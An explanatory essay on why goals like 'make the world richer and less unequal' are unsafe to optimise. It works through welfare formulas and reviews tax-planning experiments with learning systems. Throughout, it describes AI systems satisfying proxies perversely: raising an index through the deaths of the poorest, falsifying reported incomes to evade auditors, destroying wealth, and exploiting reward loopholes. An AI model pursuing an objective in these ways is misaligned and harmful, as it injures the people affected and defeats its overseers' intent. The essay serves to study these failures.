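# "Make the World Richer and Less Unequal": Specifying World-Improvement Goals That Are Safe to Optimise

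## What is wrong with asking an AI to "make the world richer and less unequal"?

A world-improvement goal is an instruction to an AI system to make the world better, such as by ending poverty or raising everyone's income. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, regard these goals as dangerous even though they sound harmless. Most people would welcome the result they picture when they hear such a goal, but a capable system acts on the criterion it was given, and outcomes that nobody pictured may also meet that criterion.

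In July 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used one such goal as a test case in a short online post: "AI, make this world richer and less unequal." He called this instruction (the goal sentence, for short) a very unsafe goal, and asked what it means and whether anyone could make it safe. His reasons emerge as he tries to work out which world the sentence describes. People understand too little about causes to know whether such a world could exist, and a world could match a glowing description, with every inhabitant healthy, free and equal, and still be a horrible place to live. The danger comes from giving the sentence to a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy it, even though its politics are mild and plenty of governments have campaigned on something like it.

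### Objectives, proxies and specifications

In the usual way of building AI, people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "standard model", and he points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that economists and control engineers work in the same way. An objective is the function or rule a system uses to rank outcomes and choose actions. A satnav's objective is typically travel time, so it ranks routes by how long they take and picks the fastest.

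Optimisation is the search for the outcome that scores best on the objective, and optimisation pressure is how widely and how well a system searches. A satnav that tries every lane in the county exerts much more optimisation pressure than one that compares three main roads. If its objective includes only journey time, it will sooner or later send lorries past a primary school to save forty seconds.

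Minutes on the road are a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want and captures only part of it. YouTube is a better-known case. Its recommendation system aimed to maximise viewing time, a rough stand-in for whether people find the videos worth watching. Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who watched footage of campaign rallies and then received recommendations for white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Videos about jogging led her to videos about ultramarathons. Her experience shows how pursuing viewing time can lead to recommendations that aren't worth watching, though it does not establish how the system treated other users. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

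A specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, so that someone can check a plan against it. For example, a builder's contract for a garden wall specifies the wall's height, materials and foundation depth. A specification differs from an objective, which ranks outcomes from worse to better. The goal "make the world richer and less unequal" is too vague to serve as either.

### A goal with no finishing line

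"Repair this bridge" is a bounded task. An engineer can state the load the bridge must carry, inspect the work and end the job. "Make the world richer and less unequal" is an open-ended goal, meaning that it never counts as achieved and more effort always scores higher. Equality has a limit, since incomes cannot be more equal than identical, but wealth does not. However wealthy the world becomes, a system pursuing this goal can still find something to do and resources to do it with.

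Russell describes a similar goal that has an endpoint. He considers sustainably raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that would be respectable in a developed country, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States. He estimates that this would require raising global output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, almost a tenfold increase. The last tenfold increase in output per person took from 1820 to 2010. An auditor could in principle confirm that the world had reached this level, but could not confirm that the world had finished becoming "richer", because that goal sets no level to reach.

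A system may not stop when it reaches its goal, even if the goal has a stated end point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to part of the book, summarises it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become a little more certain that there really are ten, and it always rates a little more certainty above doing nothing. So it recounts, builds better instruments and goes on acquiring resources.

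One could tell the agent to stop when it is 95 per cent sure that it has succeeded. According to John Danaher's 2014 commentary for the IEET, Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95 per cent by a route that humans find natural. Danaher says he does not know what to make of such remote possibilities, and some doubt is reasonable. The paperclip argument assumes an agent that maximises its probability of success and gives no weight to the effort involved. A repair crew with a budget is not such an agent, and neither is a program that runs through fixed steps and halts.

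A commenter in the reading group replied more bluntly that anyone who can specify "make ten paperclips" can also specify "and then do nothing, leaving the world to go on as usual". This seems too quick, because "as usual" covers everything in the world besides the paperclips and is much harder to specify. Bounded tasks are still much safer than open-ended ones, but only part of that safety comes from their wording. The rest comes from how the system chooses its actions. "Make the world richer and less unequal" sets no bound, so it lacks even the safety that wording can provide.

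### Three gaps in the sentence

The request can be interpreted in many ways. "Richer" could refer to total output, a typical household's income or accumulated wealth, and a policy can raise one of these while lowering another. "Less unequal" could apply to households within a country or to countries compared with each other. "The world" may or may not include people who are not yet born. People infer what is meant from context, mostly without noticing, and supporters of rival political parties infer different things. An AI has to choose an interpretation before it can rank anything, and nothing in the request rules out the one that is easiest to satisfy.

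The sentence also leaves out nearly everything else that people value. Income and equality are its listed attributes, meaning the things people value that the objective mentions. Health, privacy, friendship, clean rivers and the freedom to change jobs are among the unlisted ones. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If giving up some privacy raises income a little, the trade registers as a pure gain because the objective omits privacy. The same is true of the next trade, and so on until there is no privacy left to give up. Russell wrote only that this happens "often", but theorems published since then give conditions under which the damage must follow.

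Listing the missing items is harder than it looks. *Value is complex and fragile*, an introductory web page, uses the example of a cake recipe. No recipe warns the cook against squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas, because every cook already knows, and a list of such warnings would never end. Designers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice. The Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from such a car will answer "collision avoidance". Cars that give this very high priority drive too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

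Armstrong first argues that the goal sentence may not describe any possible world. People have a poor grasp of what causes what, and he suggests that many strong political positions depend on denying that certain trade-offs exist. A voter may want faster growth, lower taxes and generous redistribution when no available policy delivers all three. Nobody knows all the basic statistics of the present world either, so a person who read a complete description of it would not recognise it. A complete description of the world they asked for would seem just as unfamiliar, even if it were exactly right. Armstrong concludes that we should read the sentence as a change to the present world, and he bases his own construction on that reading.

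Another commenter in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion described one bad result of giving a machine a partly impossible request. The machine does the part it can, drops the rest, and leaves the world badly lopsided. This could happen with "make the world richer and less unequal" if growth and equality turn out to conflict, because a system can always achieve equality alone by making the better-off poorer.

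### From King Midas to perverse instantiation

The worry is much older than computers. As 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, retells the myth, King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that he could not eat. Russell likes to ask what a well-designed robot would have done in place of the god who granted the wish. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, he said the robot would ask Midas whether "everything" included his food, drink and relatives.

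Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the old lesson to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points by sacrificing national survival. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied this warning to cases where people cannot effectively interfere once the machine has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, but later quotations tend to drop that condition. If the bottle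 factory reported its unsold stock every evening, its owner could stop production before it did serious harm.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes chosen outcomes more probable and has no mind that could interfere. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants his mother out of a burning building, so he sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each condition he adds rules out one harmful outcome but leaves others possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

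The conclusion is stronger than the story supports, because the outcome depends on how hard the pump pushes. Suppose a rescue by firefighters is 100,000 times as likely as a gas explosion, and the pump favours the explosion by 99 to 1. The rescue is then still about a thousand times as likely as the explosion. Only much stronger pressure makes the explosion the likely result, so a wish that is tolerable with a weak pump can be lethal with a stronger one.

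Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation": a system satisfies the stated goal in a way that the people who set it did not foresee and would reject. His standard example is the goal "make us smile", which a machine could achieve by paralysing human facial muscles into permanent smiles. Danaher explains that if the programmers rule out directly interfering with the muscles, the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to "make us happy" could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

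The philosopher Nicholas Agar repeats these examples in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) but does not draw Bostrom's conclusion. He agrees that nobody has a solution yet and expects ordinary progress in AI to bring one. He argues that machines will gain the ability to act in the world gradually, and that this protects people. He is probably right that it gives designers a chance to catch crude errors while the stakes are small. It helps less with a faulty proxy, which can look sound until a system optimises hard for it.

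### Wrong goal or wayward system

In all these stories the machine does what it was told, and the fault lies in the instruction. AI systems can also fail by not pursuing the objective their designers gave them. The *Superintelligence 12* guide illustrates the difference with a GPS device. A driver who types in the wrong address will travel efficiently to the wrong place, while a device that has been wired incorrectly will more likely not work at all. Researchers often call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment. In advanced systems, however, the second may be just as serious, since a system can remain highly competent while it pursues something other than its assigned objective. The goal sentence raises the first problem, even for a machine that follows its objective perfectly.

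A safe replacement for the sentence would have to define "richer" and "less unequal" in terms that people can check. It would have to protect the unlisted attributes without relying on anyone to think of them all in advance. If the two aims conflict, or no possible world achieves both, it would have to lead to a tolerable outcome rather than fulfil only half of the request. It would also need a limit, either a level at which the system stops or a restriction on how far it may go to improve its score. These properties would have to hold under strong optimisation pressure. Wiener's factory owner discovered his problem too late, so people would have to check for these properties before the system acts.

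## What happens when "richer" and "less unequal" are turned into a formula?

Economists have spent half a century combining income and inequality into single numbers, so a computable version of "make the world richer and less unequal" can start from their work. They usually measure "richer" by mean income, which is total income divided by the number of people, and "less unequal" by the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the average income gap across all possible pairs of people (including each person paired with themselves), divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all the income.

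In *Real National Income* (1976), the economist Amartya Sen combined average income and inequality in one measure by multiplying mean income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, describes the result as an inequality-adjusted mean. If a society has a Gini of 0.3, its adjusted mean is 30 per cent lower than its mean income.

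Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Their mean income is 40. The average gap across all pairs is 32, and dividing that by twice the mean gives a Gini of 0.40, so Sen's index is 40 × 0.60 = 24. The index is also the average income of the poorer member of a pair picked at random, so it gives the most weight to the lowest incomes. An extra unit of income for the poorest person raises the index nine times as much as an extra unit for the richest. Moving 10 units from the richest to the poorest raises the index from 24 to 27.2. Doubling every income doubles the index. So far, the index seems a fair translation of the sentence.

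### Removing the poorest person

Now suppose that the poorest person dies and nobody else's income changes. The mean rises to 47.5, the Gini falls to 0.33, and the index rises by 7.9 points to 31.9. That is more than twice the gain from doubling the same person's income at the richest person's expense. Each further death of the poorest survivor raises the index again.

| Incomes of those still alive | Mean | Gini | Mean × (1 − Gini) | Total × (1 − Gini) |
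|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 24 | 120 |
| 20, 30, 40, 100 | 47.5 | 0.33 | 31.9 | 127.5 |
| 30, 40, 100 | 56.7 | 0.27 | 41.1 | 123.3 |
| 40, 100 | 70 | 0.21 | 55 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the four poorest people die, the mean income rises to 100 and the Gini falls to 0. The index is then at its maximum for these five incomes, because it can never exceed the highest income in the group.

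Economists know this fault from poverty statistics. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) point out that when a poor person dies, poverty falls by all the commonly used measures. They also cite the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that ranking societies by average well-being favours the death of everyone below the average.

The standard tests of a welfare index do not catch this fault. *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2025) sets out two of them. An index should not fall when one person's income rises, and it should rise when income moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their positions. Sen's index passes both tests because they compare only populations of the same size, so they don't check how the index changes when someone dies. Philosophers often make the same simplification. Derek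 Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), for example, compares only outcomes that involve the same people. The restriction does little harm when economists use an index only to measure welfare, but it matters much more when the index is the objective of a system whose actions affect who is alive. Researchers have already trained learning systems on rewards of roughly this form.

A different average does not help, because any kind of average improves when its worst entry is removed. The World Bank now tracks a "prosperity gap", which Kraay and colleagues define as the average factor by which people's incomes must be multiplied to reach $25 a day, so a lower gap is better. If the five incomes are in dollars a day, the gap is 1.09, and it falls to 0.74 when the poorest person dies.

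Switching to total income only partly fixes this. Every death then subtracts income, but total income × (1 − Gini) still rises from 120 to 127.5 when the poorest person dies, because the fall in inequality outweighs the lost income. A second death lowers the score to 123.3, so using the total does limit the damage in this example. But it can also favour a large, poor population over a small, rich one. A thousand people with an income of 1 each score 1,000, while five people with 40 each score 200. This is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well.

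### Keeping the dead in the count

A more direct repair is to keep people in the calculation after they die. If the poorest person stays in with an income of 0, the incomes are 0, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The mean is 38, the Gini is 0.46 and the index drops from 24 to 20.4, so the death now counts as a loss as long as nothing else changes.

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose a repair of this kind for poverty measures. They choose a normal lifespan of about 80 years and count everyone who would be alive today had they reached it. If poor people live to 40 and rich people to 80, the measure counts two poor people for each one living, and a society that is half poor by the ordinary count becomes two-thirds poor. In principle, they would assign the dead the income they would have if still alive, but their formula assumes that incomes stay constant, so it uses the income they had in life. They call the choice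 of whom to count deeply normative.

The result depends on what income the formula assigns to a dead person. If the dead person is still counted as having their old income of 10, the death leaves Sen's index at 24. Someone could then give the dead person's actual 10 units to the next poorest person and raise the index to 26.8. Assigning an income of 0 prevents this, but it makes the prosperity gap impossible to calculate, because the formula would divide by zero. It also does not protect a person whose income is already 0.

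Even the drop to 20.4 depends on the assumption that nobody else's income changes. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* notes that Kanbur and Mukherjee's method makes this assumption when it adds the missing poor. If the person with an income of 20 has been giving up paid work to nurse the poorest person, and earns 35 once the patient is dead, the index ends at 24.2, slightly above where it started, even with the patient counted at 0. An 80-year limit creates another problem, because people older than 80 are not counted at all. A heavy penalty for each death or a flat ban on killing would be better than the index alone, but either would add something to the objective that "richer" and "less unequal" do not contain.

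### Other ways to raise the number

Income leaves out anything that isn't paid for. Suppose the two poorest people look after their own children, and then each starts paying the other 10 units to do the same work. Their recorded earnings rise to 20 and 30, and Sen's index goes from 24 to 30.4, although the children get the same care as before. Income also leaves out leisure. If the poorest person doubles an income of 10 by working every waking hour, the index rises to 27.6 despite the lost free time. Household surveys have a similar limit. According to *Aging and Death under a Dollar a Day*, they show that less poor households live better in many ways, but cannot capture what those households give up in leisure or community ties.

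A system can also raise the published index without changing anyone's life. Leaving the poorest household out of the survey raises it to 31.9, the same value as if that household's only member had died. Recording the poorest person's income as 40 raises it to 32.4. Auditors catch some false statistics, but an objective that depends on reported income gives a system an incentive to evade them.

People who do not yet exist pose a harder problem. Preventing the birth of someone who would be poor keeps the index higher, for the same reason that a poor person's death raises it. The dead can be entered with an income of 0 because there is a list of them, but there is no list of everyone who might have been born. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, finds that reasonable-looking rules for measuring poverty contradict one another once population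 size can vary. For example, economists normally want a measure to stay the same if the whole population is duplicated. They might also want it to stay the same when one more non-poor person arrives. No measure can meet both of these requirements along with several other standard ones, so a cleverer index is unlikely to solve the problem.

The formula also has to specify whom it covers. If it covers a single country, exiling the poorest person raises the index just as much as killing them. If it covers the world, someone must decide whether to pool everyone's incomes or average the scores of separate countries. Parfit imagines a world in two halves that do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either everyone in one half is at 100 and everyone in the other at 200, or everyone in both is at 140. Sen's index for the pooled population is 125 in the unequal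 world and 140 in the equal one. Averaging the scores of the two halves instead gives 150 for the unequal world and 140 for the equal one. Parfit thinks that anyone who finds inequality bad in itself should naturally include everyone who ever lives, so that it would be bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now, but few governments that promise to reduce inequality mean to include past generations.

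### Choosing how much inequality matters

Sen's index builds in one rate of exchange between income and equality. The British economist Anthony Atkinson made the rate explicit. His method asks what income, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this the equally distributed equivalent income. For *n* people it is

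(the average of each income raised to the power 1 − ε)^(1/(1 − ε)),

where ε (epsilon) states how much inequality matters. When ε is 1 this expression breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place. The Atkinson index is the percentage by which the equivalent income falls short of the mean.

When ε is 0, inequality does not matter and the five people's equivalent income is their mean, 40. For the same incomes, it falls to 29.9 when ε is 1 and 22.9 when ε is 2, and it approaches 10, the income of the poorest, as ε grows. The corresponding Atkinson indices are 0, 0.25, 0.43 and, in the limit, 0.75.

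Suppose a government moves a little money from one person to another who has half as much, and some of it is lost in administration. If the parameter ε is 1, the transfer is worth making as long as less than half is lost. If ε is 2, it is worth making as long as less than three-quarters is lost.

A policy that doubles the richest person's income from 100 to 200 and cuts the poorest person's from 10 to 9 raises the mean from 40 to 59.8 and the Gini from 0.40 to 0.54. On any ordinary reading, it fails the "less unequal" half of the goal. Yet Sen's index rises from 24 to 27.6, and Atkinson's equivalent income also rises when ε is 1. When ε is 2, Atkinson's measure falls from 22.9 to 22.3. Whether the policy is an improvement on Atkinson's measure therefore depends on ε, which the goal doesn't specify.

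Few people have practice in choosing that number. Kraay and colleagues searched EconLit, a database of economics research, and found 61,493 documents that mention average income, 744 that mention the Atkinson index and 258 that mention Sen's index.

The Gini also measures only relative inequality. If half the population has an income of 10 and half has 20, the Gini is 0.17, and it is the same if the incomes are 1,000 and 2,000. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, finds it hard to deny that inequality is worse when the gap is 1,000 than when it is 10. Someone who agrees with him needs a measure of absolute gaps, and by that measure doubling every income makes the world more unequal.

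### Does equality matter in itself?

The choice of number depends partly on why inequality is bad, which is disputed. It may be bad only for its effects, such as envy or the power that some people gain over others. Parfit examines the stronger belief that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The main difficulty he raises for this belief is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be in one way an improvement, however it happens. Someone who holds this belief has to accept that a natural disaster would be in one way good if it destroyed the extra wealth of the better-off and helped nobody. They also have to accept that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better than leaving some people sighted and others blind.

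Most egalitarians also value people being well off, so they can reply that levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) does not think this is enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. He proposes the priority view instead, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and only the recipient's own level counts. Parfit compares this to altitude, since people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On the priority view, the disaster is not good in any way.

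Temkin defends equality by attacking the principle that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He thinks this principle gives the levelling-down objection its force, and he argues that it fails in other cases. For example, a choice made today can determine which people will exist later, so a bad choice may be worse for no particular person. The principle also conflicts with the belief that people should fare as well as they deserve, whether or not that makes anyone better off. Temkin thinks undeserved inequality is unfair, and he accepts that levelling down removes some unfairness. He adds an argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson that the priority view conflicts with the same principle. If it does, adopting the priority view does not avoid the objection.

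I've seen no knock-down answer on either side, and a person designing an objective cannot wait for one. 

A system acts on the overall ranking of outcomes, which depends on the weight given to equality. If the richest of the five people loses 60 units and nobody gains, Sen's index falls from 24 to 21.6. But if the equality term is squared, so that the formula is mean × (1 − Gini)², the same loss raises the score from 14.4 to 16.7. A system with this objective would have a reason to destroy the money.

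To separate the views, Parfit compares an outcome where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at *N* and half are at 200, and asks how high *N* must be for the unequal outcome to be better. He suggests that people who value both equality and well-being may find it hard to say which outcome is better when *N* is between about 120 and 150. He thinks they have no principled way to decide, whereas each formula gives a definite answer.

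| What matters | Formula | Unequal outcome is better when *N* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of benefits | Mean | 100 |
| Priority to the worse-off, milder | Atkinson equivalent, ε = 1 | 112.5 |
| Priority to the worse-off, stronger | Atkinson equivalent, ε = 2 | 120 |
| Well-being and equality | Mean × (1 − Gini) | 133.3 |
| Well-being and equality, with more weight on equality | Mean × (1 − Gini)² | 149.1 |
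| The worst-off person | Lowest level | 150 |
| Equality alone | 1 − Gini | Never (at *N* = 200 the two outcomes tie) |

Atkinson's formula suits the priority view because, in a fixed population, it gives the same ranking as a sum of everyone's levels in which gains at higher levels count for less. In Sen's index, by contrast, the weight on a person's income depends on how many others are poorer. Parfit's figures represent how well off people are rather than their incomes, and a unit of money usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. A designer who has only income data must therefore estimate how much good money does at each income level before deciding how much extra priority to give the poor.

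The table leaves out the common view, held by some egalitarians, that inequality is objectionable only when it results from injustice, such as someone denying others their fair share. On this view, two identical lists of incomes can differ morally because of how they came about, but any formula that takes only incomes as input gives both lists the same score.

We can't rely on a vote to pick the formula either. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) discusses several such formulas as possible goals for AI systems, and cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method short of dictatorship can turn individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking while meeting some basic conditions. The paper suggests holding AI systems to the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is desirable, and leaving other outcomes unranked. Sen's index instead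 ranks every pair of outcomes, including those people disagree about, and it ranks the death of the poorest person above that person's survival.

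## What happened when learning systems were trained to raise both income and equality?

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Harvard University and the software company Salesforce tested whether a learning system could balance income and equality better than existing tax schedules do. The system's only task was to set income tax in a small simulated economy. Its reward was very close to total income × (1 − Gini), one of the formulas that can rise when the poorest person dies.

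### Four workers and seven tax rates

Four simulated workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns 11.3 coins for the least skilled worker and 22.2 for the most skilled. Every action takes labour. Each worker tries to gain coins without too much labour, and each extra coin counts for less than the one before. The workers start with no knowledge of the economy and learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Without taxes, they come to specialise. The less skilled workers gather materials and sell them to the most skilled, who builds houses. Their incomes end up very unequal.

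A further learning system, the planner, sets the taxes. Each run has ten tax periods, and at the start of each period the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's score is equality × productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold and equality is

1 − Gini × *N*/(*N* − 1)

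for *N* workers. The fraction stretches the Gini so that equality is exactly 0 when one worker owns everything. Because the score is a product, the planner cannot do well on one half of it alone. When Zheng and colleagues tried sharing all income equally, they got almost perfect equality, but the workers produced so little that the score was poor.

They compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, the 2018 United States federal rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula gives the best tax rate at income *z* as

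(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*).

*G* is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people earning more than *z*, and *α* compares the number of people earning about *z* with the number earning more. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep a smaller share of what they earn. If *G* is 0.4 and *α* is 2, the best tax rate is 55 per cent when *e* is 0.25 but only 23 per cent when *e* is 1, so a poor estimate of *e* leads to a badly set tax rate.

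The planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez tax, which came second. Compared with no tax, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

Part of that 16 per cent may reflect a weak baseline. The 2020 experiment estimated *e* from the workers' past incomes and tax rates, and used the formula with weights that do not directly target equality × productivity. In the peer-reviewed version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) tried many values of *e* and kept the one that scored best, which was about 3 rather than the usual estimate of about 0.87. Against this stronger baseline, the planner's lead was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten.

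The ordinary estimate fails largely because the workers affect one another. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the most skilled worker buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although neither ever reaches that bracket. Saez's formula leaves out such effects. In a simpler economy without them, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula, which is good evidence that the learning method works.

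The schedules the planner found in the richer economy are harder to interpret. With four workers, it put its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins. A person can read all seven rates, but Zheng and colleagues say these economies are too complex for anyone to give an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

### Workers who time their income

The most skilled workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 50. Workers did this under both the planner's taxes and the Saez tax, which charge lower rates on some high incomes, but not under the US rates, which rise with income.

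The planner kept its lead despite this. But the workers had no way to hide income, so the experiment covers tax avoidance but not evasion, which a real tax authority would also face.

Zheng and colleagues also paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to play the workers. They removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and tested one fixed tax schedule taken from the planner. The planner's clear lead on equality × productivity, the score it was trained to raise, did not carry over to people. In 51 games, the schedule did about as well on that score as the Saez and US taxes and significantly better only than no tax. In a second batch of 60 games, it beat all three alternatives on a different measure, which adds up the players' own utilities and gives more weight to players with fewer coins.

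Even these results warrant some caution. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins, which they attributed to connection failures and inactive players. But production is half of the score, so excluding these games could inflate the score of a schedule under which players sometimes gave up. Human players also blocked each other's access to materials and trapped rivals in corners, which the simulated workers did not do. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) wrote in a later preprint that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

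### A rule trained to win votes

Someone at Salesforce had to choose the formula. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid that choice by training a system to design a rule that people would vote for, a method they called Democratic AI. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the four-player investment game they used. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, or 10 each in the equal version. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

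The rule for dividing the fund affects how much people contribute. Under an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a player earns more by keeping it, and contributions fell from round to round. The table compares three standard rules in a case where the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The last column gives the share of votes that the AI's rule won against each standard rule, across all the levels of inequality tested.

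| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Training on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the team recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under that rule, and the team used their games to improve the simulated players before searching again. In the final tests, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and then voted. A rule's share of the votes set its chance of governing some further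 paid rounds, so players had a reason to vote for the rule they preferred.

The AI's winning rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when starting amounts were most unequal, where it took 47.4 per cent of the vote. It did better against human designers. In the preprint of the same work, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) report that they trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who tried both the AI's rule and a human designer's choices, 63.3 per cent preferred the AI's rule.

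In a comparison that bears directly on proxies, the team trained a second system in the same way, but on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this system paid out mainly to the three poorer players, which seemed certain to win three votes out of four. But when real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too. Both systems had the same aim, but the second was trained on players who didn't react as real people do. Overall, 57.2 per cent of 736 people preferred the rule trained on imitations of real players.

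Votes are also a proxy for fairness. A rule can win a majority by treating a minority badly, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be used this way. They suggest building protection for minorities into the objective, much as constitutions do. Somebody would have to write that protection, which would bring back the problem they wanted to avoid.

### Populations of language models

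More recent experiments replace the simulated workers with characters played by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) created up to 100 workers from US census data on income and demographics. Each worker has a short biography and chooses how many hours to work each week. One is a 32-year-old who runs a technology start-up and feels that high taxes punish success. The planner, also a language model, reads a record of past tax rates and their scores, then proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points per bracket.

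The planner reached 62 per cent of the best score with tax years of 8 steps and 90 per cent with tax years of 128 steps. With short tax years, it evaluated each policy before the workers had finished adjusting to it.

With seven brackets, the planner's taxes scored 93 per cent above the current US rates, while a tuned Saez schedule scored 114 per cent above them. The abstract reports gains over Saez, but in the results section Saez scores higher in both of the settings compared. The comparison is a little unfair to the planner, since the tuning started from the planner's own solution and improved on it. In the simulation in *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, a language-model planner had the best outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's. A language model can evidently find decent tax rates in this kind of simulation, but whether it beats the economists' formula seems to depend on the set-up.

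The 93 per cent is a gain in the sum of the workers' utilities, so it doesn't mean that anyone became 93 per cent richer. Percentages of utility have no plain meaning, because the zero point on a utility scale is arbitrary. In the seven-bracket test, a worker's utility also falls sharply when the language model playing that worker judges that the character is dissatisfied with the taxes. Karten and colleagues show one worker for whom the final taxes removed almost all of this penalty, so at least some of the gain comes from a model's judgements about whether simulated workers are satisfied.

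The formula can also reward the planner for making a worker worse off. It divides each worker's utility by their income before tax, so that the poor count for more. A worker with a utility of 10 and an income of 50 adds 0.2 to the score. If high taxes lead this worker to work less, and income falls to 25 and utility to 8, the worker adds 0.32. Incomes before tax stayed stable during the run, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this loophole, but a stronger optimiser might.

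In another version, the workers elected the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off than the other two. This is the kind of majority rule the DeepMind team had warned about. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the latest tax plan.

These experiments are small. The planner and all the workers run on one language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small for such a model, and the workers' skills never change.

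### Actions the planners did not have

Within their limits, the tax planners did what supporters of the goal sentence would hope for, making simulated incomes much more equal with a modest loss of output. The formula they used had known faults, but these did little harm because the planner could only choose tax rates and the same workers were there at the end of every run.

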